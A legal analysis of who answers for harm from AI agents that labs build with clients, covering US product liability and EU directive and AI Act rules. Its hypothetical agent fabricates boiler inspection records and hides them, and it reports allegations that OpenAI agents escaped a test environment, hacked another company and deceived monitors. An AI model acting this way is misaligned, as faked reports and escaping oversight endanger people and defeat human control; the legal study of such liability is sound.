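A product liability claim requires a product, a defect, an injury that the defect caused, and a kind of harm that product liability law compensates. Whether an agent is a product is a hard question. The other three elements are easier to follow if we assume for now that it is.

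The defect would probably be in the design. The usual definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The tenant could offer as the alternative a harness that keeps an inspection open until an inspector uploads a certificate. Such a harness would have cost little to build, and a good engineer would think of it.

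California law is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

A product can also be defective because its maker gave inadequate warnings. The lab would reply that it tells every customer, in its terms, to check the model's outputs. The tenant could answer that a general warning about mistakes doesn't prepare anyone for an agent that invents records and hides them.

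Causation is harder to prove because the agent never touched the boiler. The tenant has to show that a real inspection would have found the fault and that somebody would have repaired it in time. Proving why the agent made the false entry is a separate problem. A personal injury clearly counts as harm, but most of the housing company's losses do not.

### When the maker of a part answers for the whole

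The lab could accept all this and still argue that it only supplied a component. Under Section 5 of the Restatement, the seller of a component is normally liable only in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, the component is sound, but the seller "substantially participates" in integrating it into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

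Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted section 5 in 2001. Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, reported that every court presented with the underlying doctrine had accepted it. California follows the same rule, according to *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, one of the state's standard jury instructions.

The main reason for protecting suppliers is that they don't know what their customers are building. *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article in favour of section 5, argues that suppliers would otherwise need experts to test every customer's product and would have to raise prices to pay for them. It also considers two objections: an injured person may get nothing if the assembler is bankrupt, and suppliers may choose to stay ignorant of how customers use their parts. It replies that bankruptcy is a risk in most product cases, and that a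 supplier with superior knowledge of a particular danger may be liable anyway.

This reasoning works well for a lab that sells access to a model and never sees what the customer makes with it, but poorly for a lab that has put engineers in the client's office to learn what the client is making.

The Restatement's drafters tried to distinguish participating from merely helping in official comment e. A seller may participate substantially by accepting an invitation to design a component that will perform specifically as part of the finished product, by helping to change the product so that it accepts the component, or by having a large say in which component to use. A seller who only builds a component to the buyer's specifications, or only provides technical services or advice "concerning a component part", is not liable on this ground.

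Most of the decided cases are about machinery, often assembled inside one company's plant for its own use. That makes them a better match than one might expect for an agent that a lab and its client build together.

The Tennessee case began at Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu supplied the presses for a production line, and another company, Orii, drew the layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a "light curtain", a beam that stopped the line if something blocked it. But Orii's unloading robot sat in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain off. McArthur Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

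Nobody disputed that the press itself was sound. When the case returned to the federal appeals court, the court held that a jury could still find that Komatsu had substantially participated in the integration (*Davis v. Komatsu American Industries Corp*, Jones, 2001). The main evidence was that Komatsu's presses were wired to take commands from Orii's controls and that the two companies had discussed how to integrate them before installation. A forward-deployed engineer does more integration work than that in the first few weeks.

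*Chubb Custom Insurance Company v. Venmar Ventilation, Inc*, a case about a fire, is closer still. Venmar made ventilators but knew little about motors, so it relied on a supplier, Fasco, to design a custom motor and advise on how to fit it. One of Venmar's employees called Fasco "a business partner rather than a mere parts supplier". Fasco denied having any role in the final design, and Tunheim (2009) left that dispute to a jury. Venmar complained partly that Fasco had failed to recommend a safer part that would shut an overheated motor down for good instead of letting it restart. A client could make the same complaint about a lab's engineer who never suggested asking for certificates.

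Choosing a product's parts may be enough to make a company answer as its maker. In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co., Inc* (Goldberg, 1999), a recycling plant told a distributor how fast its conveyor should run, and the distributor worked out which components were needed and whose to buy. Rhode Island's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the distributor had participated in the design. The company that made the conveyor's pulley had never dealt with the plant, and the court's majority dismissed the claim against it.

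Suppliers win when they do not take a substantial part in the customer's design. An aluminium plant in Texas had a machine that sometimes started fast when the operator had selected slow. The plant had designed and wired the control panel around a general-purpose Toshiba device that regulated the motor's speed. A jury awarded an injured worker and his wife $430,610. Carter, in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, held that Toshiba had no duty to them, because supplying a 46-page manual and a telephone helpline was not substantial participation in the panel's design.

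Liability also depends on the scope of the job. Ranger designed, produced and installed a conveyor for a paper company, and the danger arose where the paper company's own truck met the conveyor. The court in *Ranger Conveying & Supply Company v. Daryl Davis* ruled for Ranger because the conveyor had no design defect and Ranger had not helped to integrate it into the larger system. A lab could cite this case in its defense if it built only the scheduling agent and the client designed the process for certifying boilers.

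Makers of car seats have also won in court. Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine* describes one such win in 2014. In a Florida case, *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, a seat maker won even though it had designed the seats with the car company.

Fischer (2002), a law professor, wrote that the cases on suppliers' liability often appear "confused and contradictory". They make more sense if helping to design the component counts less toward a supplier's liability than helping to design the whole product. The seat maker in *Bearint* helped to design a seat, whereas Venmar said that Fasco had helped to design the ventilator.

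### Prompts, tools, permissions and fine-tuning

If the model is the component, the agent is the finished product, and most of a lab engineer's work on site is integration. An engineer who explains how the model handles long documents is giving advice about a component, but is designing the agent when deciding what it may do with the maintenance database.

| Work | Closer to technical advice | Closer to substantial participation |
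| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Publishing a general guide to writing instructions | Writing the agent's instructions, including what counts as a finished inspection |
| Tools | Documenting how the model can call other software | Choosing to connect the agent to the live maintenance database |
| Permissions | Warning the client that write access is risky | Letting the agent close an inspection without a certificate |
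| Fine-tuning | Offering a tool that customers use by themselves | Training a version of the model for this client, on examples the lab's engineers chose |

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, is probably the clearest case of participation when the lab does it for one client, because it closely resembles designing a component specifically for the finished product. The lab's best reply would be that it only built to order, since the client specified the examples and the target. That would be hard to maintain if the client had hired the lab because it didn't know what to specify.

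A seller that participates in the integration is liable only if the integration makes the product defective and the defect causes the injury. If the lab's engineers required a certificate and the client's staff removed the requirement a year after handover, the lab could argue that the agent was safe when its engineers left. Tennessee's statute, for example, protects a maker whose product becomes dangerous through a later change that the maker could not have foreseen.

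However, section 5 does not clearly require that the supplier itself made the mistake. Komatsu's known contribution was the wiring and the discussions about integration, and the injury happened because a light curtain was off, owing to where Orii's robot was placed. The appeals court still sent the case to a jury. By the same reasoning, a lab that helped to integrate the model could be liable for a bad permission set by the client's staff, if that permission was part of the joint design.

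If the lab's engineers built most of the agent, the tenant could argue that the lab manufactured the finished product, so the rule about parts does not protect it. The tenant could also argue that the model itself was defective, because a better-trained model would not have faked a record.

That second argument divided the judges in the conveyor case. Justice Goldberg thought the pulley's maker might be liable because it sold a safer pulley to other customers. The majority disagreed because the pulley was harmless until someone installed it without a guard. A lab would make the same argument about a model that can only write text until someone gives it access to a database. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the pulley, a model may already have a dangerous tendency when the lab supplies it, such as a tendency to fake its results.

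### *Garcia* and the claims that followed

The best-known American ruling on AI as a product concerns a consumer chatbot. Character Technologies offers an app in which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

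The company had argued that software is not a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the court rejected this argument for the design claims, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the app is a product to the extent that the defect arises from its design, but not to the extent that the complaint concerns ideas or expressions within the app.

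A false inspection record is a piece of writing, and American courts have long been reluctant to treat the contents of writing as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The tenant's lawyers should therefore focus on the design that let the agent close an inspection without evidence, and say less about the false sentence in the record.

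The ruling on Google in *Garcia* is even more relevant here. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud processors. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker that substantially participated in integrating its component into the app. It would not have been enough that the app used similar technology that Google had made public.

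This part of the ruling looks generous to the claimant, because renting out processors is very different from designing an app. A later court might well require more involvement. But a lab whose engineers wrote the prompts and set the permissions would be at greater risk of liability under either approach. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said that it strongly disagreed and "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

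The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia had pointed to Google's internal reports about the dangers of its earlier model. The court noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a platform that treats all its users alike. Most of a forward-deployed engineer's work is likewise tailoring a lab's services to a client's needs.

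*Garcia* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court had to assume the allegations were true. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats the ruling as an extension of earlier decisions about social media, in which courts looked at how a platform worked and did not exempt it for being a service. Other commentators disagree about whether the ruling is a good development. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI without new doctrines.

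Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new suits against the company by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in a single week of October. Many of the states' accusations resemble those they had made against Meta, which settled in August. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a university shooting. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A lab that had designed an agent with its client would struggle to argue that it did not know what the agent was for.

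### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general filed *People v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, rather than on product liability. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the practices it objects to.

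The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public it had strict controls. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

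These allegations concern a lab's own experiments, with no client involved, and a win for the state would not establish that an agent is a product. The case could still help someone like the tenant, because the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the state proves this, a lab will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to hide false records.

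### Blaming the agent

California has also removed one defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. This probably covers everyone in the boiler case, since the lab developed the model, the engineers modified it or built on it, and the housing company used it.

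Under AB 316, the lab can't defend itself by blaming the agent rather than a person or a company. The statute leaves other defences alone, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It doesn't settle whether the lab or the housing company is responsible, so each can still argue that the other is at fault.

Because defendants can no longer rely as much on an agent's autonomy, they will probably argue instead that they could not have foreseen the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this defense should do little to help them. Liability generally requires that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, but not necessarily exactly how it would happen. Since published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions, the paper treats a particular agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk.

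*Mobley v. Workday* offers another way to sue a supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen candidates, and was rejected each time. He sued Workday for discrimination, though it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claim continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The employers had allegedly let Workday's software make part of the hiring decision, rather than just apply their criteria. In May 2025 the court let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed for a nationwide group of applicants.

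A lab that runs an agent for a landlord also performs a function the landlord has delegated. But Mobley's theory depends on federal discrimination statutes, which cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. The tenant would need a housing or safety law with similar wording. Without one, Mobley is only an analogy, and it fits a lab that keeps operating the agent better than a lab that has handed it over.

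### Is a co-built agent a product or a service?

Strict liability covers products but not services. Under the Restatement, a product is normally a tangible thing sold for use or consumption, though other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. A service is not a product, even when provided commercially. The drafters noted that commercial law treats mass-marketed software as goods and software developed for one customer as a service.

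That is a serious problem for the tenant. Character Technologies offered the same app to millions of people, whereas there is only one copy of the boiler agent, and it resulted from months of consulting. The client also paid twice as much for engineering as for the model, which makes the arrangement look even more like a service.

The tenant's best answer is that custom work can produce a product. Sharp's press line and the recycling plant's conveyor were each designed for a single site, and the courts still applied product law to them. But those were physical machines that could crush a hand. A court already uneasy about calling software a product may not want to extend the term to a scheduling agent built for one company.

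Calling the model a product does not fully solve this, even though the lab sells it to many customers. The rule on substantial participation applies when a seller helps to integrate a component into a *product*. If the finished agent is a service, the tenant can't use that rule and has to prove either that the model itself was defective, which is harder, or that the engineers were negligent.

More work by the lab's engineers may therefore help a client's case by providing better evidence that the lab participated, but hurt it by making the whole project look more like a service.

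### The tenant's $3 million and the company's $12 million

If the court accepts that the agent is a product, the tenant can claim the $3 million from the lab, the housing company, or both. The company's own $12 million is different because of the economic loss rule.

The US Supreme Court gave the best-known version of the rule in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered several supertankers sued for repair costs and lost income after the ships' turbines broke down, damaging only themselves. The Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself. A buyer whose purchase works badly has lost the benefit of a bargain, which is a matter for contract law. *East River* was a maritime case and does not bind state courts on their own law, but most states have a similar rule. California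 adopted one in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965).

Most of the housing company's loss, from the new inspections to the lost business, is of this kind. The company could argue that the agent damaged its maintenance records, which are separate property, but correcting them would account for little of the loss. If the faulty boiler had also wrecked a building the company owned, it would have a much stronger claim for the repairs. For nearly everything else, the company has to rely on its contract, under which it might recover $6 million or nothing.

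The economic loss rule has exceptions. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made a helicopter part but kept certifying that the part met the agreed specification. California's Supreme Court let the buyer sue for fraud despite the rule. An engineer who told the housing company that the agent had passed its tests, knowing that it had not, could expose the lab in the same way, though honestly overlooking the danger would not.

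The housing company might also be able to claim part of the tenant's $3 million from the lab. The ventilator case arose from a claim like this, after Venmar settled with the building owner's insurer and asked Fasco to contribute. The two companies also disputed whether their contract required Venmar to indemnify Fasco. If a jury put 40% of the responsibility on the lab, the housing company could seek $1.2 million, unless its indemnity to the lab cancelled the claim.

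Product liability could therefore move at most $3 million of the $15 million to the lab. The claim is still very valuable to the tenant, because the lab might be the only defendant with money if the housing company went bankrupt. If the indemnity were then worthless, the lab would have to pay the damages itself.

### Whether makers of AI should be strictly liable

Scholars disagree about whether courts should extend maker liability to AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey argues that courts should. She compares AI with medical devices that change after a regulator approves them. Lawsuits over injuries bring out information that a single check before sale would miss.

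In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil goes beyond ordinary product law and supports strict liability for developing and deploying dangerous AI systems, whether or not anyone can find a defect. Under ordinary negligence rules, a claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and nobody may yet know how to train a model that reliably does what it should. This is a good argument about models in general, but it matters less in the boiler case, where requiring a certificate would have prevented the false entry however the model was trained.

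On the other side, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, says that early wins such as *Garcia* encourage lawyers to bring more cases, which might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". It also says that the early wins may come to nothing.

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott makes the more specific objection that the law judges human workers by whether they were careless but exposes a machine's maker to strict liability for the same work. That could discourage companies from using a machine even when it is safer than the person it replaces. Abbott would instead hold the makers of such machines to the standard of a reasonable person. This would help a lab whose agent occasionally misread a note, as any clerk might. It would do little for the lab in the boiler case, because a reasonable clerk does not invent inspections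 and hide them.

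## The case that the lab answers as a maker under European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4(1)). An American court would first have to decide whether an agent built for one client is a product, but the directive mostly removes that question in Europe. As in American product law, makers are strictly liable for defects.

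24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*, a guide for businesses, explains that the directive covers software installed on a device, hosted in the cloud or sold as a subscription. It also warns companies not to assume that custom-built software is exempt. Both points help the tenant, because the boiler agent is custom-built and its model runs on the lab's computers.

### The start date and the missing national laws

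The directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026. The cutoff was originally December 9, but a correction in May 2026 moved it a day earlier. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply in the EU. Putting into service means the first commercial use of a product that nobody has placed on the market before, such as an agent that a company builds for itself.

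Co-built agents already running predate the new rules, so the previous directive, from 1985, still governs them. Lawyers have long argued about whether that directive covers software. But later changes to an agent could bring it under the new rules. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a substantial modification through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new release. Putting a new model into an old agent could qualify if it makes the agent riskier in a way nobody had planned for.

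A directive sets out what law national parliaments must pass. Until they pass it, a person generally can't rely on the directive in court against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The deadline for all 27 member states is December 9. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Some of the twelve may have finished since then, but Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

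### One agent, several makers

Under Article 4(10), a company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has one designed or manufactured, puts its name on one, or makes one for its own use. The housing company had the agent designed and uses it, so it is a manufacturer even if nobody on its staff wrote any code. The lab's engineers developed the agent, so the lab fits the definition too. The article does not limit a product to one manufacturer.

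The lab could defend itself under Article 11(1)(a), which exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The lab could say that it only sold engineering services and that the housing company put the agent into service. It might add that the directive's recitals (introductory notes that guide interpretation) treat the mere source code of software as information rather than a product. The tenant would answer that the engineers delivered a working system for money, and that any commercial supply of a product for use in the EU counts as making it available on the market (Article 4(7)).

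The tenant's argument is stronger if the lab delivers a finished agent than if its engineers add code to a system the client already owns. No court can have ruled on this distinction yet. It is the closest the directive comes to the American dispute about products and services.

Even if the lab wins that argument, it could still be liable as the maker of a component. Article 8(1)(b) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so a model that the agent reaches over the internet should qualify.

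Unlike American law, the directive has no separate rule for a seller who takes a substantial part in integrating a component that is not defective. A lab whose model is not defective is therefore liable only if it counts as a maker of the whole agent or of a part that is defective, such as the harness.

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This defence suits a lab that only sold access to a model, because the housing company would have designed the agent that could close an inspection without a certificate. Read literally, the defence applies whoever designed the product, but a court is unlikely to excuse a lab because its own engineers designed the agent badly. The lab might also point to the housing company's instruction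 to "clear the backlog", but the company gave that instruction to the agent, and the defence concerns instructions to the component's maker.

### Updates and changes after handover

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market (Article 11(1)(c)). Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of a necessary safety update or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control when it makes or authorises a change, or when it can supply updates, even if it never supplies any.

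A lab that hosts the model will usually have this control for as long as the agent runs. Suppose the agent works properly for six months, and then the lab replaces the model with a version that records inspections that never happened. The lab can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe at handover. It could also be liable if it learned that the model produces false records and didn't supply a fix needed for safety. But the existence of a better model doesn't by itself make the old one defective (Article 7(3)).

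The lab has a better argument about the harness, which the client's staff usually run after the engineers leave. If the engineers no longer have access to the code and the lab cannot update it, the harness is probably outside the lab's control.

Now suppose the client's staff remove the certificate requirement a year after handover. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer of it. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. If they don't, Article 4(18) sets two conditions:

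- the change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- the change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or increases the level of risk.

Removing the requirement clearly increases the risk. Whether anyone foresaw the change depends on what the lab's engineers wrote down. If they predicted that staff under pressure would remove the requirement, the lab will struggle to argue that the change was substantial, and the tenant can ask why it was so easy to make. The change may also remain within the lab's control if the lab consented to it, and a handover manual that teaches the client's staff to edit permissions might count as consent. A careful lab would therefore list the safeguards that nobody should remove without retesting the agent.

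### Proving the defect

The tenant still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them (Article 10(1)). Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. This could matter in the boiler case, where the lab would call the agent a scheduling tool and the tenant would reply that the purpose of scheduling boiler inspections is to stop boilers from hurting people.

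The two companies hold all the prompts, logs and test results. Under Article 9, once the tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the lab may not be able to simply hand over a million lines of logs. Reed Smith warns companies that disclosure could extend to communications with their in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged.

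The court must presume that the product is defective if a defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that each one it presumes is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

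Article 10(4) could help a lot when an agent hides what it did. The penalty for failing to disclose is less useful, because it only covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a lab that never kept logs has none to disclose.

It is unclear how generously courts will apply the presumptions. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that is less demanding than "excessive difficulties" and may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

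The lab might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Article 11(1)(e) protects a maker if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect at launch or while the product remained in the maker's control. That defence might work for a strange new tendency in the model, but it would not work for the missing certificate requirement, which any competent reviewer could have noticed. Member states can remove the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

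### The boiler case in Vilnius

Suppose the housing company is in Vilnius and launches its agent in January 2027, when Lithuania's new law will be in force. Article 5 gives natural persons (human beings) the right to compensation, so the tenant qualifies. Article 6 covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and resulting losses such as missed wages. It would also cover a ruined sofa, because it excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. An insurer that has paid for the tenant's treatment may be able to take over that part of the claim.

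If both companies are liable, the tenant can claim the whole $3 million from either of them (Article 12(1)). The lab can't reduce the amount by showing that the housing company contributed to the injury, but a court may reduce it if the tenant was partly at fault (Article 13). If the lab is American, the tenant can also pursue whoever imported the defective product or component into the EU, which might be the lab's European subsidiary. The lab can't use its standard terms to limit its liability to the tenant, even if the tenant had accepted them (Article 15).

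The two companies then divide the cost under national law (Article 14). If the lab has paid everything and a court finds it 40% responsible, the lab can recover $1.8 million from the housing company. An indemnity in their contract could make the housing company pay the remaining $1.2 million, since Article 15 only protects the injured person.

The housing company could cite Article 12(2) to resist the indemnity, though the argument is not very strong. Under that article, a manufacturer that integrates a micro or small company's software can't bring claims against that company if it waived them by contract. The housing company could argue that this rule would be unnecessary if every supplier could already get such a waiver, but the article doesn't forbid waivers for larger suppliers. The labs' deployment ventures are too big to use the exception, since a small enterprise must have fewer than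 50 staff.

The housing company cannot recover its own $12 million under the directive, because it is not a natural person and Article 6 does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which are strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

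### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly sets out who must make an AI system safe and demonstrate this to regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of an AI system built on that model. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A company can be both the provider and the deployer of the same agent.

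The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system and make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is on a list that includes credit scoring, hiring and access to education.

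The boiler agent is probably not high-risk. The closest item on the list covers safety components in the supply of gas and heating, but it concerns critical infrastructure, which is quite different from a calendar for home visits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines safety components to exclude systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation. But the definition includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the tenant's lawyers would have some basis for arguing that it covers the boiler agent.

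Assessing the creditworthiness of people applying for flats is on the list, however, so Article 25 would matter if the housing company extended the agent to do that.

### Article 25 and the name on the agent

Article 25 identifies when someone other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This happens in three ways:

- **Branding:** a company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The parties can still divide the duties differently by contract.
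- **Substantial modification:** a company substantially changes such a system, and it remains high-risk.
- **Changed purpose:** a company gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The credit checks would be an example.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but under the amended Article 25(2) it must still help the new provider. It has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. It can avoid these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Labs may well add this to their terms, but it would be hard for a lab to rely on it if its own engineers had helped add the credit checks.

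Article 25(4) has no such exception. Under it, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tools, services or components for that system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. "Services" should include the work of forward-deployed engineers. The amendment also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 25(2) or (4).

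When lab staff build an agent under the client's name, the client is usually the provider from the start. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has others develop a system and puts it into service under its own name. The lab remains the provider of the model and becomes a supplier under Article 25(4), even if its engineers wrote every line of the harness. If they deliver the same agent under the lab's brand, the lab is the agent's provider. FIS would presumably be the provider of any credit agent it sold to European banks under its own name, no matter how much of it Anthropic's engineers designed.

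The Product Liability Directive depends less on the name, because developing a product is enough to make a company its manufacturer.

| Situation | Provider of the agent under the AI Act, if high-risk | Manufacturer under the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab sells the agent under its own brand | Lab | Lab |
| Lab staff build the agent under the client's name | Client | Client, and probably the lab |
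| The client builds the agent alone on the lab's model | Client | Client for the agent, lab for the model |
| The client rebrands an agent that the lab already sells | Client | Both |

The name can also determine who supervises the agent. The July amendment generally gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group provides both. The AI Office would probably supervise an agent sold by the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls. If the client is the provider, a national authority usually supervises the agent.

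Article 25 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed that to December 2, 2027 for uses on the list and August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already in service before those dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A credit agent launched next spring could therefore run for years without being subject to these duties. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

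### Why a fine does not compensate the tenant

The AI Act doesn't determine who pays for an injury. It gives the tenant no right to damages, and the fines the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. A company might meet every duty under the Act and still be strictly liable for a defective product, or break a paperwork rule without hurting anyone.

A breach can still help the tenant in court. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the directive, the court would presume an agent defective if it failed to meet a safety requirement of the Act that applied to it and protects against the injury suffered. Most of those requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they may never apply to the boiler agent, so for now the tenant would have to show a breach of another mandatory safety rule to rely on this presumption.

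### What the withdrawn directive left to national law

The European Commission proposed another law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. Both companies and individuals could have used the directive, so it might have helped the housing company more than the tenant. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

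National law therefore decides most of what the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Article 2(4)(b) of the directive preserves claims for breach of contract and for fault, but the results will vary by country. German tort law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. French law is more open to such claims but usually requires parties to a contract to sue under that contract. In both countries, the housing company would mostly have to rely on its contract with the lab, which may cap the lab's liability.

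Some European politicians want to try again to pass AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers were divided. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The revised directive already covers chargers and the software in them, so the case for a new law is stronger for financial losses and claims by companies.

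### Whether these roles fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act was a poor fit for agents from the start, because it assumes clear system boundaries at launch, fairly stable risks, and a clearly defined party for each duty. But a model provider can't anticipate every risk that appears once someone gives the model particular tools in a particular business, and the system's provider relies on the model provider to explain how the model tends to fail. They also criticise the Act's focus on accuracy, since many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer. Accuracy scores have another weakness, since the boiler agent could book every real visit correctly and invent the rest.

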